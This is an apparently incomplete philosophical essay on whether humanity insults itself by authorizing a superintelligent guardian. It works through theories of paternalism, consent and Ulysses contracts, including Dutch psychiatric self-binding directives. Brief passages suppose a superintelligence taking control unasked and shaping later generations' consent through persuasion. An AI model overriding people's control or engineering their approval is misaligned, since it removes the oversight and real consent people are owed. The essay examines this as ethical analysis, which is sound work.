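# Can Humanity Insult Itself by Authorizing a Superintelligent Guardian?

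## How care can be an insult, and what choosing a guardian changes

Paternalism is acting in another person's affairs for her good while substituting one's own judgment or agency for hers. Seat-belt laws are the standard example in public policy, and a doctor who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient is a common one in medicine. Most people think paternalism is in some way objectionable even when it does good, but philosophers disagree about why.

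Suppose Nora, a competent adult, owes six thousand pounds on two credit cards. She knows what the interest costs her, and she has decided to pay slowly so she can keep renting the workshop where she restores furniture. Her friend Helen thinks Nora will never clear the debt by herself, so she calls the lenders and pays all of it without telling Nora.

Nora is now six thousand pounds better off. She has lost no options, since she can keep the workshop and borrow again tomorrow. The money was Helen's to spend. Helen kept the payment secret, which probably explains part of what Nora will resent when she finds out. It can't explain all of it, because Nora would still have had a complaint if Helen had announced the payment beforehand and made it over her protests.

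A traditional definition of paternalism fits this case badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes that an act is paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without her consent, and is done only because the agent believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Helen acted for Nora's good and without her consent, since the entry counts a person who is unaware of the help as not having consented. But it is unclear whether Helen interfered with Nora's liberty or autonomy. The entry raises the same doubt about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and leaves it unresolved.

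Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, describes a case much like Helen's payment. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and each morning his brother Malcolm buys every carton of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Malcolm violates no right and may even add to Angus's freedom, since Angus wants to quit. Fox still thinks this is a clear instance of paternalism. Malcolm could have talked to Angus but instead managed him like a child.

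That thought leads to the insult account, which holds that paternalism is wrong because it is motivated by, or expresses, a low opinion of the person's judgment. Its proponents disagree about whether the motive or the expression makes it wrong.

### Three versions of the insult

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, gave the version from which much of the later discussion starts, in an article of 2000. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), quotes her definition in full. A acts paternalistically toward B when four things hold:

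- A's conduct aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on her sphere of legitimate agency.
- The conduct substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's.
- It concerns B's own interests, or other matters that legitimately lie within B's control.
- A acts on the grounds that her own judgment or agency on those matters is, or is likely to be, in some respect superior to B's.

Helen meets all four. If she had come into money and just liked giving presents, she would not satisfy the last clause, and the payment would be a gift, though an awkward one. Shiffrin does not require that A be trying to benefit B. In her example, an audience member at a conference is asking an important question badly, and a colleague cuts in to ask it properly. The colleague may care only about the question, but she has still taken over something that was the speaker's to do. Shiffrin thinks the motive behind such a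 takeover is insulting because it shows a failure to respect the other person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or her right to control the matter.

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, thinks this is too broad. In a 2011 book, he set two conditions, which Fox quotes. First, A must be trying to improve B's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values in a particular decision or situation that B faces. Second, A must be acting on the judgment that B, even with the relevant information, cannot make the right decision or manage the situation in a way that serves her own good.

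Quong's conditions, unlike Shiffrin's, involve no comparison, so Helen could be hopeless with money herself and still insult Nora by assuming that Nora is hopeless too. They also include a proviso about information. Suppose Helen had learned that the lenders would sue in the morning, could not reach Nora, and paid for that reason. She would then have doubted what Nora knew rather than Nora's ability, so Quong's conditions would not be met.

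For Cornell, the insult lies in what an act expresses, whatever the agent's motive. He defines an act as paternalistic if and only if it gives another person some benefit, not necessarily a net one, and implicitly expresses the claim that the agent knows better than she does what will benefit her. The wrong lies in making that claim to someone about her own affairs. In his example, a park ranger bans climbing on some rocks to protect a rare lichen. There have been accidents on the ledge, and climbers can fairly criticize the ban as paternalistic even though the ranger never thought about them. Legislation gives Cornell a further reason to set motive aside. Some members vote for a motorcycle-helmet law to save riders from themselves, others to cut hospital costs or to please a donor, so the statute has no single intention to assess.

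On this account, what an act expresses depends partly on which justifications are available for it. A guest who wears a pirate costume to a cocktail party shows disrespect to the hosts even if he only meant to be funny, because "it's funny" is not an acceptable justification there. So when Nora learns of the payment, she doesn't need to guess at Helen's feelings. She can ask what could justify paying off a competent woman's debts behind her back, and whether any justification avoids assuming that she could not manage them.

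A secret payment is somewhat awkward for Cornell's view, since it is unclear what an act expresses while nobody knows of it. A defender of Cornell can reply that an act, like a letter, has a meaning before anyone reads it. Shiffrin and Quong avoid this difficulty because Helen held her low opinion from the start.

Fox rejects the assumption, made in most of this literature, that paternalism is a special and especially grave kind of insult. He distinguishes recognition respect, which we owe people as moral agents, from appraisal respect, which people earn by being good at something. Paternalism fails to show recognition respect, but so do other wrongs, such as burglary. In Fox's view the helper's concern even softens the insult, because it acknowledges that the person being helped matters for her own sake, and it partly excuses the helper when the interference turns out to be wrong. On this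 reading, Helen's main fault is trespassing on Nora's decision, and her affection counts somewhat in her favour. That does not mean friendship gives her a licence to interfere. Baumann and Betzler (2025), in *Paternalism in Friendship*, argue that in clear cases reasons unconnected with the friendship settle whether the interference is permissible, and the friendship only makes it morally better or worse.

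Fox agrees that there is an insult and that it lies in treating a person as less than a full equal. His correction is about how much that insult matters.

The insult remains even when the helper is right, because respect limits what we may say or do to people on account of their failings, even real ones. A stranger who stops a woman in the street to tell her she is overweight insults her even if she is. Helen may be right that Nora would have been in debt for another ten years, but by acting on that opinion she still treated Nora's decision as one Nora was not fit to make.

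### From a friend to a guardian

Suppose Nora had asked Helen to take over the debts. The complaint then seems to disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that any sensible view must distinguish between doing good to people at their request and doing it against their will. Even Cornell, who doubts most appeals to consent, allows that binding Odysseus to the mast hardly seems objectionable when he ordered it himself. The request might also change the relationship. The philosopher Schroeder describes wrongful paternalism as treating someone as if you were her parent when you are not, and Nora's request might give Helen a role she otherwise lacked. How far a request can do this is harder to settle than it looks, because the person may later try to take it back, as Odysseus does when he pleads with the crew.

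Asking a friend to settle one bill is also very different from asking her to run one's affairs. A guardian is someone or something that decides for another's good, and the ward is the one it decides for. People authorize someone or something when they give it the right to decide for them, so that its decisions count as made in their name. If Nora authorizes Helen to manage all her money and Helen sells the workshop lease, then in a sense Nora has sold it, even if she only hears of the sale afterwards.

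The usual definition of a superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If humanity appointed such a guardian to take Helen's role, two things in the debts case would change.

Whether care is an insult depends partly on how far the claimed superiority extends. Cornell thinks people should put up with a good deal of correction, because "I have less of a sweet tooth than you" is compatible with equality between the speakers. He objects to wholesale superiority, the claim to judge better than someone in general rather than on one occasion or subject. A husband can take his wife's word about vegetables partly because she sometimes takes his about something else. Humans would have little or no such guidance to offer a superintelligence in return, and by definition its claim to judge better would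 be both general and true. As Nora's case showed, the truth of such a claim does not remove the insult.

The other change concerns motive. Helen has an opinion of Nora, but a superintelligence might have no opinions of anyone in the sense Shiffrin's and Quong's definitions require, and then nothing it did would be insulting by those definitions. On Cornell's account, the lack of opinions would make no difference, because what matters is how the guardian's interventions can be justified to the people subject to them. Fox imagines a perfectly impartial utilitarian who improves people's lives to raise total happiness and cares for none of them individually. He denies that such an agent is a paternalist, and the softening effect of affection would be missing too. A machine guardian could easily resemble this agent more than it resembles Helen. So whether a reader thinks a superintelligent guardian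 can insult anyone depends partly on which account they accept.

### Who insults whom

Suppose Nora has a brother, Paul, who owns half the workshop. Nora signs over the workshop's accounts to Helen along with her own, and nobody asks Paul. Several complaints are now possible, and people arguing about guardianship often switch from one to another.

Each time Helen, as guardian, decides something for Nora, she may insult Nora by implying that she decides better. Advocates raise a similar charge in the law on adults with cognitive disabilities, objecting that deciding on someone's behalf expresses a view of her as inferior, deficient or child-like. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (2024) disputes that reading, so the charge is not settled even there. For humanity, the complaint would be against the superintelligence, and the natural reply is that humanity asked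 it to decide.

People who authorize a guardian may also insult themselves. By handing over her money, Nora may be announcing that she can't be trusted with it. An act has a self-demeaning message when it implies that the person performing it has low standing or competence. It is not obvious that anyone can insult herself, since insults usually involve one party setting itself above another. But if people can insult themselves, Nora's request, which seemed to answer the complaint against Helen, is what demeans Nora.

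Paul's grievance is different, and it corresponds to the authorizers' insult to people who did not agree. Nora has treated his affairs, too, as better managed by Helen. Quong's definition easily covers this if she did it for Paul's good because she doubts his ability. Shiffrin's fits less neatly, because Nora thinks Helen, not Nora herself, is the better manager. But Nora has substituted her own judgment about who should manage for Paul's, and that decision was as much his as hers.

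Cornell's discussion of singling out helps explain when this last insult is worse. A seat-belt law applies to everybody, so it marks out nobody as especially foolish. The American welfare reform of 1996 required poor people to work for their benefits, while richer people kept receiving mortgage-interest subsidies with no such condition. Many critics took this as a message about the poor, and about black people and unmarried mothers in particular. Likewise, a majority that places itself under the guardian along with everyone else says less against the dissenters than a majority that exempts itself. It still says something against them, because the majority chose its guardian while the dissenters, like Paul, had theirs chosen for them.

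Any of these can occur without the others. A superintelligence that took control unasked might insult the people in its care even though nobody had authorized it. If humanity authorized a guardian unanimously, there would be no dissenters to insult, but humanity might still demean itself. A majority could have respectable reasons for wanting a guardian and still wrong the minority by imposing one.

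### The questions in order

Anyone judging a proposed guardian can work through six questions. Their order matters because the later questions are about the authorization, and there is no authorization without a live request.

1. *Is the request still in force?* People withdraw requests, and circumstances overtake them. Some of those who asked may have died. If nothing is left of the request, the guardian stands where Helen stood when she rang the lenders.

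2. *Does the guardian override a later refusal?* Nora may say "stop" in March to an arrangement she made in January. While she raises no objection, her January request has only to cover acts she still accepts. Once she objects, it has to outrank her present word, which asks far more of it.

3. *How much do people hand over?* Cornell notes that guests at a dinner party accept the host's authority over the meal, so he may remove the cashews to save their appetites. They have not accepted his authority over their weight. A request covers what it covers, and a grant of everything also comes closest to conceding wholesale superiority.

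4. *What reason do they give for handing it over?* Daylight saving time benefits people by changing their behaviour, and in Cornell's view it insults no one, because the government can tell each citizen that he knows perfectly well what is good for him and merely can't shift everybody's working hours alone. "We cannot coordinate" and "we cannot judge" might lead to the same guardian. They say very different things about the people who appoint it.

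5. *Who agreed?* Everyone, a majority, a few governments and a single company are different authorizers, and each leaves a different set of people in Paul's position. Children and people not yet born cannot agree at all.

6. *On what terms?* The charter of a guardian is the set of terms under which it acts: its scope, duration, review and removal. Proposals for a superintelligent guardian need reading for these above all, because two guardians with the same powers and the same electorate differ greatly if the wards can dismiss only one of them.

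## Whether a request removes the guardian's insult

Nora also smokes. She has tried to quit twice and failed, so she gives Helen her last carton and asks her to hide it until the end of the month. Helen does, and Nora never asks for it back. At any point in the month, Nora would say that she still wants it hidden.

This case is about as favourable to a helper as any could be. Nora is competent, she asked in plain words, and her request stays in force throughout. The case is harder if she demands the carton on the tenth day. If Helen can still insult Nora, a request from humanity won't be enough to clear a guardian of insult either.

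### Definitions that leave nothing to ask

On many definitions, Helen does not act paternalistically, because paternalism requires acting against the other person's will. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) collects five such definitions. Gerald Dworkin writes of interfering with people against their will, and Joel Feinberg of forcing adults, like children, to act for their own good whatever they wish. The requirement is less obvious in David Archard's definition, in which the paternalist discounts the other person's belief that the behaviour does not promote her good. But if both want to promote her good, discounting that belief amounts to acting against her will. The consent clause in the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition leads to the same result.

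Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, reaches this result from a theory of what the insult is. He holds that paternalists intercede in the workings of another person's rational will, and that this counts as paternalism only when it is unauthorized. Paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, not the other way around. If Nora authorizes Helen, Helen does not intrude on her agency, so the insult does not arise.

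These results depend largely on how paternalism is defined, however. Helen might not count as paternalistic and still look down on Nora while reaching for the top of the wardrobe. Cholbi grants that some ways of treating people as inferior are not paternalistic, so even on his account Nora could have a complaint.

The conditions that Shiffrin, Quong and Cornell set out include nothing about consent. If Helen takes the carton for Nora's good because she thinks Nora is hopeless, that meets Quong's conditions, even though Nora shares her low opinion. Quong seems to have had cases of weak willpower in mind. Cholbi reports that Quong dropped the comparison between helper and helped partly because someone can doubt a friend's willpower without thinking her own is any stronger.

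### Doing what someone asks for the wrong reason

Groll argues that, contrary to what most people assume, we can do what a person wants because she wants it and still fail to respect her will about her own good. His argument matters a great deal for a guardian that acts on request.

He starts with a case much like Helen's secret payment. Sabina is quietly paying off her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, so he has no will on the matter for her to act against, but she still seems to be acting paternalistically.

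In a variation, Ernest badly wants Sabina to pay but hasn't got round to asking. She pays without considering what he wants. Her act fits his will by luck, and Groll thinks it at least shows a paternalistic attitude. One could reply that Ernest surely wants her to pay only with his permission. So Groll changes the case again: Ernest is embarrassed and wants the problem to go away without anyone consulting him. Sabina now does exactly what he wants, but she still isn't responding to him.

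Groll thinks the trouble these cases show is that Ernest's will did nothing to determine what Sabina did. He doesn't claim that the cases refute the usual definitions, since defenders might patch those definitions, for instance by counting what Ernest would say if someone asked him.

A person's will can determine what someone else does in two ways, as two hospital patients illustrate. Bob and Carl both need a feeding tube, and both refuse the operation. Bob is competent. He understands that the risk is small and the benefit large, but he doesn't think the operation is worth it. Carl is confused about where he is, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never been competent to make such decisions. Suppose that neither man gets the tube, and that in each case the person in charge gives the same reason, that the patient doesn't want it.

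Bob's will is structurally decisive, meaning that it settles what the doctor may do because the decision is Bob's to make. His refusal works like an order. It excludes the medical reasons from the doctor's decision, so the doctor can't discount it by pointing out that refusing is bad for Bob. Carl can't give such an order, so the person deciding for him can only ask what would be good for him. His wishes are part of the answer. Forcing surgery on a frightened man might do more harm than the tube would do good, and Groll thinks that shaping one's own life can be good in itself even for someone who falls short of medical competence. Carl's will is substantially decisive if such considerations make following it best for him, and the surrogate follows it for that reason.

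Groll shows what is odd about orders by comparing them with testimony. It makes no sense to tell someone, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it," whereas it does make sense to say, "I know your demand will do no good, but your making it gives me a reason to comply." So Bob's refusal does not get its force from being wise.

Now suppose Bob's doctor leaves him alone because he wants her to, but she thinks about his wishes the way the surrogate thinks about Carl's. She tells him that she has weighed everything and decided against surgery, since he doesn't want it. Bob gets the outcome he asked for because he asked for it, but he has reason to be annoyed, because the decision wasn't hers to make. On Groll's criterion, A acts paternalistically toward B when A acts for B's good and does not treat B's will as structurally decisive in determining what A should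 do.

It follows that a guardian could carry out every request its wards made, exactly and because they made it, and still disrespect them if it treated the requests as information about what keeps people well. "They do better when they feel that someone listens to them" is a decent reason for granting a wish, but a guardian that acts on it treats the person who made the wish as Carl.

The difference between Nora's request and Bob's refusal complicates the comparison. Bob can refuse surgery but can't simply demand it, because the doctor may have reasons against operating that have nothing to do with him. Likewise, Helen can decline to take the carton because she doesn't want it in her house. On the view of authority that Groll considers here, Nora could object only if Helen declined purely because she thought it would be better for Nora to learn self-control.

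Groll does not think it is always disrespectful to treat a request as Carl's surrogate would. Zella owns a large company, and her employees petition her to ban trans fats from the cafeteria for the sake of their health. She becomes persuaded that the ban would be good for them and introduces it, though she doesn't think she needs their permission for such things. By Groll's criterion she acts paternalistically, because she weighed the petition and did not take it as settling the matter, but he judges that she does nothing wrong. Eleanor, who owns a similar company, surveys her employees about the same ban, finds them unanimously against it, and imposes it anyway for their own good. Many people would say that she acts wrongly.

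On Groll's preferred explanation, paternalism toward a competent person is impermissible when the paternalist sets her will aside partly because he thinks she is likely to fail to exercise sound judgment. Eleanor thinks that about her employees, but Zella has every reason to think hers are judging well. A more obvious explanation is that competent people have authority over matters of their own good. But Zella's employees are as competent as Eleanor's, so this explanation implies that both employers act wrongly or neither does. Groll mentions that one could accept this and say that Zella's policy is fine but she should not have set herself up as a benevolent overseer.

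A guardian, then, would not disrespect us just by weighing our requests, but it would if it weighed them because it expected us to judge badly. But a superintelligence might well expect that. Groll says the paternalist need not think the other person's judgment is terrible, only that she is exercising it less well than he would.

It isn't obvious whether humanity would then be in Bob's position or in Carl's. Carl isn't failing to use sound judgment, because he has none on the matter at hand, so his surrogate does him no wrong. A guardian might propose a treaty or medical treatment whose risks and benefits no human could grasp, and on those matters its wards might resemble Carl. But they are ordinary competent adults when deciding whether to have a guardian or how to spend their evenings. The argument also has a gap in Bob's case. Most people think paternalism is wrong even when the low estimate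 is accurate, and Groll doesn't explain why. He calls it a hard question that depends on what makes autonomy valuable. If the guardian is a superintelligence, low estimates would normally be accurate.

### What the request does to the message

Cornell looks at how Helen could justify her act. "You asked me to" is a very good justification, and it implies little about Nora beyond what she has already said about herself. It does imply a weakness of will, and Cornell intends "knowing better" to include claiming only to be the better agent, but the weakness is confined to cigarettes.

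Cornell's concession about Odysseus does not extend to other writers' use of the example. They hope to defend paternalism in general by showing that people consent to it in some sense. But most motorcyclists never consented to a helmet law, so these writers have to appeal to what motorcyclists should agree to, or would agree to under better conditions. Cornell doubts that either makes anything permissible.

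He offers an argument from humility instead. We all misjudge our own good fairly often, so we can't reasonably complain every time someone acts on that fact. If his wife starts making him eat healthier food now and then, she doesn't have his consent, but it would be a little arrogant of him to complain. The argument only covers limited interference. If she nags him about everything, he has every right to object.

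One of Cornell's examples is close to Nora's. Two friends who smoke have planned several times to quit together and have always backed out. They fly to a remote part of Canada for two weeks of fishing, and after take-off one of them reveals that he has removed all the cigarettes. Cornell thinks this may well be permissible, partly because the friend smokes too, so his act does less to suggest that he is the better judge in general. It would look worse coming from a non-smoker. The philosopher Douglas Husak had already argued that paternalism can be acceptable between people who share a vice. Cornell goes further and allows the helper to claim some superiority, as long as he doesn't claim to be superior in general.

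In a companion example, the friend never forces anything. He tapes photographs of the smoker's children to her cigarette packets, emails her pictures of diseased organs, makes her ask permission to smoke near him, and triples the price of cigarettes at the pharmacy he owns on her street. She can resist each of these more easily than she could get off a plane, but Cornell still finds his behaviour almost certainly unacceptable.

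A superintelligent guardian could not use the same excuse as the friend on the fishing trip, because it would have no cigarettes to give up alongside us and would probably share few of our vices.

Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, raises a more basic problem. If an act is insulting because of what it expresses, then the insult depends on circumstances that seem to have little to do with the wrong. Cornell's park ranger could remove the insult by adding the words "delicate lichens" to her sign. Or suppose two governments ban smoking in public places purely to protect non-smokers, but one has a long record of looking after its citizens for their own good and the other has none. On Cornell's theory, the first government's ban is likely to be paternalistic and the second's is not, though the policies and motives are the same.

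Turner then supposes that the second government's legislators come to believe that smokers can't look after themselves, and pass their ban for this reason without saying so. The citizens trust them and suspect nothing, so the ban doesn't express a low opinion of smokers. On the expressive theory, an insider who denounced it as paternalistic would therefore be mistaken. Turner concludes that the theory makes secret paternalism impossible, which he finds very hard to believe.

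Turner also imagines a government that spends decades persuading its people that a state shows respect by taking care of them, until nobody feels insulted by its policies any more. The policies, the motives behind them and the options people have lost are all the same as before. In case this sounds like brainwashing, he invites us to suppose that the government persuades people in good faith through open debate. It still seems odd that a successful public message could remove the wrong. A defender of the theory can insist that these citizens ought to feel insulted. Turner replies that whatever they ought to feel insulted by must then be the real objection, and the theory does not specify what that is.

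Turner presents this as a cumulative case and admits that people who like the expressive theory may accept some of these implications. Cornell stresses how much the insult depends on context. But the objection is especially strong for requests. Suppose Helen had been planning for weeks to get rid of Nora's cigarettes because she considers Nora feeble, and Nora's request happened to come before she acted. Helen now has a respectful justification, and on Cornell's account she insults nobody. A guardian with a mandate from humanity could answer every complaint in the same way, whatever it thought of us. So even if the guardian expressed no insult, we would know very little about how it regarded us.

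Turner thinks the question "Is that how you think of me?" expresses what bothers people about paternalism. Conduct can express an attitude by revealing it, as slamming down a book reveals anger. It can also carry an insulting meaning that the agent doesn't share, but Turner thinks this matters rather little in the case of paternalism. So if a guardian had no low opinions of people to reveal, Turner would presumably not worry much about insult and would look instead at how much control people had lost over their lives.

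### Asking for care in everything

Suppose the month goes well, and Nora asks Helen to take charge of the rest of her life, including her money, diet and working hours. Helen now seems to be claiming the wholesale superiority that Cornell objects to. Can Nora's request remove that insult too?

Nora's request arguably removes the insult, because she made the decision herself and Helen respects it by doing as she asked. Helen can truthfully say "You asked me to" about the workshop, just as she could about the carton.

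But a general request explains less than a specific one. If Nora wonders why the carton is on the wardrobe, her own request is the complete answer, because she made the judgment and Helen only found a place out of reach. If she wonders why Helen has given up the lease on the workshop, the answer is that Nora asked Helen to do whatever she thought best, and Helen thought this best. Helen's part of that answer is a claim to know better, which she has to make again with each decision. So the request removes the complaint that Helen is meddling in what is none of her business, but not the claim to superior judgment in general, which Helen now makes with Nora's permission.

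Groll's distinction supports the same conclusion. Nora has a will about who should decide, and Helen can treat that will as structurally decisive. But Nora, like Ernest with his debts, has no view about most of the particular decisions, so in those Helen has no will to obey and must go by Nora's good. Groll thinks that deciding for someone solely on the basis of her good is inherently paternalistic. He says this about surrogates for patients like Carl, and he thinks it is permissible in their case. Extending that permission to cases where the person could have decided for herself would take further argument.

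Nora could make the request less sweeping. If she tells Helen to clear the debts and keep the workshop whatever happens, many of Helen's decisions will serve ends Nora chose, and Helen will need only claim to be better at arithmetic. Nora's reason for asking could also matter, since she might ask only because she is busy. Neither point helps with a bare request to do whatever is best.

Turner would instead describe the danger as damage to autonomy. He discusses another pair of Cornell's examples, about an overworked wife. In one, her husband cancels her Friday meetings, marches her out of the office and takes her sailing for the weekend. In the other, he never forces her to do anything, but he hides her phone, rearranges her home office and fails to pass on messages. Cornell thinks the second husband behaves worse because he implies that she can't run her life. Turner agrees that he behaves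 worse, but because he does more damage to her autonomy. That damage depends on how forceful an interference is, how many choices it affects and how valuable the lost options are. The sailing weekend is forceful, but it leaves her working life broadly as she wants it, whereas the second husband repeatedly manipulates her surroundings.

By this measure, a month without cigarettes takes away almost none of Nora's autonomy. Handing over everything takes away a great deal, because it covers so many choices, and asking for it doesn't reduce their number. Giving up control is itself a use of autonomy, but it may be the last large use she makes of it.

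Turner also distrusts pervasive care because a government's claim to know better becomes less plausible the more subjects it covers. This reason mostly doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which would in fact know better. His related worry, that such a government's motives may be sinister, still applies.

### Consent that came later, or never came

Nora actually asked. Defenders of paternalism often have to make do with less, and the substitutes do not work equally well against an insult.

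Some consent is tacit. Groll suggests that when we buy a friend a present, we rely on a standing permission, which she can withdraw by making it clear that she hates our presents. Tacit consent is still actual consent, and it can take the place of a request if the giver would stop when the friend withdrew it.

Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under suitable conditions. John Rawls, whom Cornell quotes on this, thought it rational for people choosing the principles of their society to accept some penalties that would protect them from their own foolishness. That may show the penalties are reasonable, but appealing to hypothetical consent can make an insult worse, because "you would have agreed if you had been thinking clearly" repeats the offending claim. The appeal works better when a practical obstacle prevented anyone from asking, as in the version of the debts case where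 Helen couldn't reach Nora before the lenders sued.

Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see the wisdom of the restrictions, and he called what the parent hopes for "future-oriented consent". *The Duty Against Paternalism* (2003), a Princeton dissertation, defends a bolder view, on which we may intervene in someone's life only with her consent, but she can give that consent after the intervention. On this view, a concerned paternalist may act permissibly before anyone has agreed.

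Suppose Nora thanks Helen six months after Helen paid off her credit cards. If consent can work retroactively, it may settle whether Helen had the right to pay, but it is much harder to see how it could remove the insult. Helen already had a low opinion of Nora in January, when she rang the lenders. Her only defence then was that Nora would thank her one day, which is another way of claiming to know better. In June, Nora can forgive the insult or decide that it was worth six thousand pounds, but she can only forgive it if it was an insult in the first place.

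Later consent is also unreliable when the helper can influence it. A parent who makes Dworkin's wager has years to shape the child's opinion of the outcome. A guardian would have the same opportunity with whole generations, and might be far better at persuasion than any parent or government. People raised under it might thank it sincerely, much as the citizens in Turner's example stopped hearing an insult, but their gratitude would be poor evidence that their grandparents had not been wronged.

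### The cigarettes, account by account

The table applies each account to three versions of Nora's request. Most of these philosophers don't discuss a case quite like it, so the entries extend their views. Fox's entries rest on his idea that the insult lies in treating someone as less than a full equal.

| Account | Helen hides the carton because Nora asked | Nora asks, but Helen thinks her hopeless and would have hidden it anyway | Nora asks Helen to decide everything |
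|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions requiring action against the person's will | Not paternalism | Not paternalism | Not paternalism while the consent stands |
| Cholbi | Authorized, so no paternalism | Still authorized; any slight is of another kind | No paternalism within the limits of the authorization |
| Shiffrin | No insult: Helen acts on the request, not on a belief in her own superiority | Insult | Insult where Helen acts because she thinks her judgment better |
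| Quong | No insult, if the request is her reason | Insult, even though Nora shares the low opinion | Insult where doubt about Nora's ability moves Helen |
| Fox | No insult: the two talked as equals | A mild insult, softened if Helen cares about her | Depends on whether Helen still treats her as an equal |
| Cornell | At most a limited and tolerable message | The same, since the same justification is available | Probably an insult, because the decisions imply wholesale superiority |
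| Groll | Respectful: Nora's will settles the matter | Disrespectful, though Nora gets what she asked for | Paternalistic in decisions guided only by Nora's good; disrespectful if Helen doubts her judgment |
| Turner | Almost no loss of autonomy | Almost no loss, but a bad attitude that could come to light | A large loss of autonomy |

All the accounts clear, or nearly clear, Helen if she acts because Nora asked. They disagree about her if she would have done it anyway, though in both cases the carton sits on the same wardrobe for the same month. Nora could probably tell which is true, because she has known Helen for years and can read her face. Nobody would know a new superintelligence that well, and asking it would help only as far as people could trust the answer. While the wards still want what the guardian thinks is good for them, its conduct gives them no evidence either way, just as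 Nora would learn nothing from Helen's conduct until she asked for the carton back.

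## Ulysses contracts: when earlier consent overrides a present refusal

On the tenth of the month, Nora asks Helen to return the carton she had asked her to hide. Helen should probably hand it over, since a request to hide something normally lapses when the person who made it changes her mind. But suppose Nora had foreseen this and told Helen on the first of the month, "I'll come and ask you for it, and you're not to give it to me whatever I say." Helen then has two conflicting instructions from the same competent adult and must disobey one.

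Nora's statement on the first was a Ulysses contract, an advance instruction to override one's own later refusal. The contract is named after Odysseus, whose Latin name is Ulysses. Psychiatrists and their patients have made the most serious use of the idea, and in the Netherlands such an instruction can have legal force.

### What Odysseus arranged

In the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Odysseus that he will have to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast and keep him there even if he begs. When he begs, two of the men tighten the ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

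Odysseus's plan to be tied to the mast depends very little on anyone's opinion of him. He expects his judgment to fail only while he hears the Sirens, and he trusts it before and after. The trigger is the island, which everyone on board can see. The crew's only job is to keep him tied up until the song ends.

The crew also don't have to think they are wiser than their captain. Any of them would jump overboard if he heard the song, and they can restrain Odysseus only because they have wax in their ears. They resemble the smoker on Cornell's fishing trip, who could interfere with his friend partly because he shared the vice. Circe does know more than Odysseus, but she only tells him what will happen and how he could listen safely, and leaves him to decide whether to listen.

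But the wax would also have blocked a useful warning. If Odysseus had seen a rock that the steersman had missed and shouted, the crew would have pulled the knots tighter. Helpers who ignore everything a person says after a certain moment also ignore things he would have wanted them to hear.

### From drafting to release

The psychiatric version is the self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, the patient signs it with a member of her treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. It suits people with bipolar and psychotic disorders, whose capacity to decide comes and goes.

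Suppose Marit, who lives in Utrecht, has bipolar disorder. In her manic episodes she stops sleeping, refuses her medication and gives away money she can't spare. Between episodes she is well, and she would rather spend two weeks on a ward than lose another job. Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, reproduces the law that applies to her, with proposed changes. Anyone aged sixteen or over may bind themselves to compulsory care if they can reasonably assess their own interests in the matter.

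Marit and the clinician responsible for her care write the directive together. They have to describe the circumstances in which staff must treat her to prevent serious harm, which compulsory measures staff may use, and for how long at most. These measures can include forced medication, seclusion and limits on visitors. Marit and the clinician also have to state when compulsory care ends, how long the directive stays valid, and which relatives or friends to contact. An independent doctor, or another approved expert, then certifies whether Marit can assess her interests. Marit, the clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign.

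Months later, Marit stops sleeping and refuses her tablets. Before her clinicians can act on what she signed, a judge has to authorize the treatment and a second, independent psychiatrist has to review the case. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) explains these requirements in its comparison of Dutch, German and Swiss policy. The general conditions for compulsory care in the Netherlands are that voluntary care is impossible, nothing less burdensome would work, and the treatment is proportionate and likely to be effective.

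Marit may change or withdraw her directive only by the procedure she used to make it. When she is well, she needs another certificate and another round of signatures. During an episode, she must persuade an independent doctor that she can still assess her interests, so shouting "I take it back" at the ward staff has no legal effect.

Completion rates for self-binding directives in the Netherlands have stayed very low since the law first provided for them in 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). The paper is based on interviews with seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals who had worked with them, and one policy expert. Many professionals knew little about directives. A crisis can develop in a couple of days, but one nurse practitioner who expected a court's authorization within three days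 did not get it. One ward learned a week late that a patient's directive asked for immediate medication.

The government has put out a draft bill for consultation, also on Internetconsultatie.nl, that would let clinicians start treatment once an application has reached the court, before the judge has ruled. This would make directives more useful but remove a check while the patient is objecting. *Choosing to limit choice*, a 2012 article on the Dutch rules, had already argued that overly detailed regulation threatens the patient empowerment that directives are meant to bring. Safeguards against treating Marit too early also increase the risk that staff will treat her too late.

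The trigger is also much harder to recognize than the Sirens' island. One patient, whose directive permits "a bit of excitement", told van Melle and colleagues how hard it is to tell normal high spirits from the start of mania. Another patient's sister called to say that things were going badly. The clinicians had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

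Other countries weigh advance instructions differently. In Germany, doctors must respect an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment even when the patient is in hospital involuntarily, and she can cancel the refusal without formalities. Swiss doctors need only take a committed patient's directive into account. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides for formal advance decisions, and reformers have promoted the advance choice document, in which a patient records her wishes for a future crisis. This document informs clinicians but does not by itself authorize them to treat her against her will.

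Under the Dutch rules, Marit's advance request for treatment carries special legal force. But Gloeckler and colleagues note that if she had instead refused psychiatric treatment in advance, doctors could override her refusal once she met the criteria for compulsory care. It is hard to call Marit's will structurally decisive, in Groll's sense, if it binds her doctors only when they would agree with it.

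### When the person refusing is still competent

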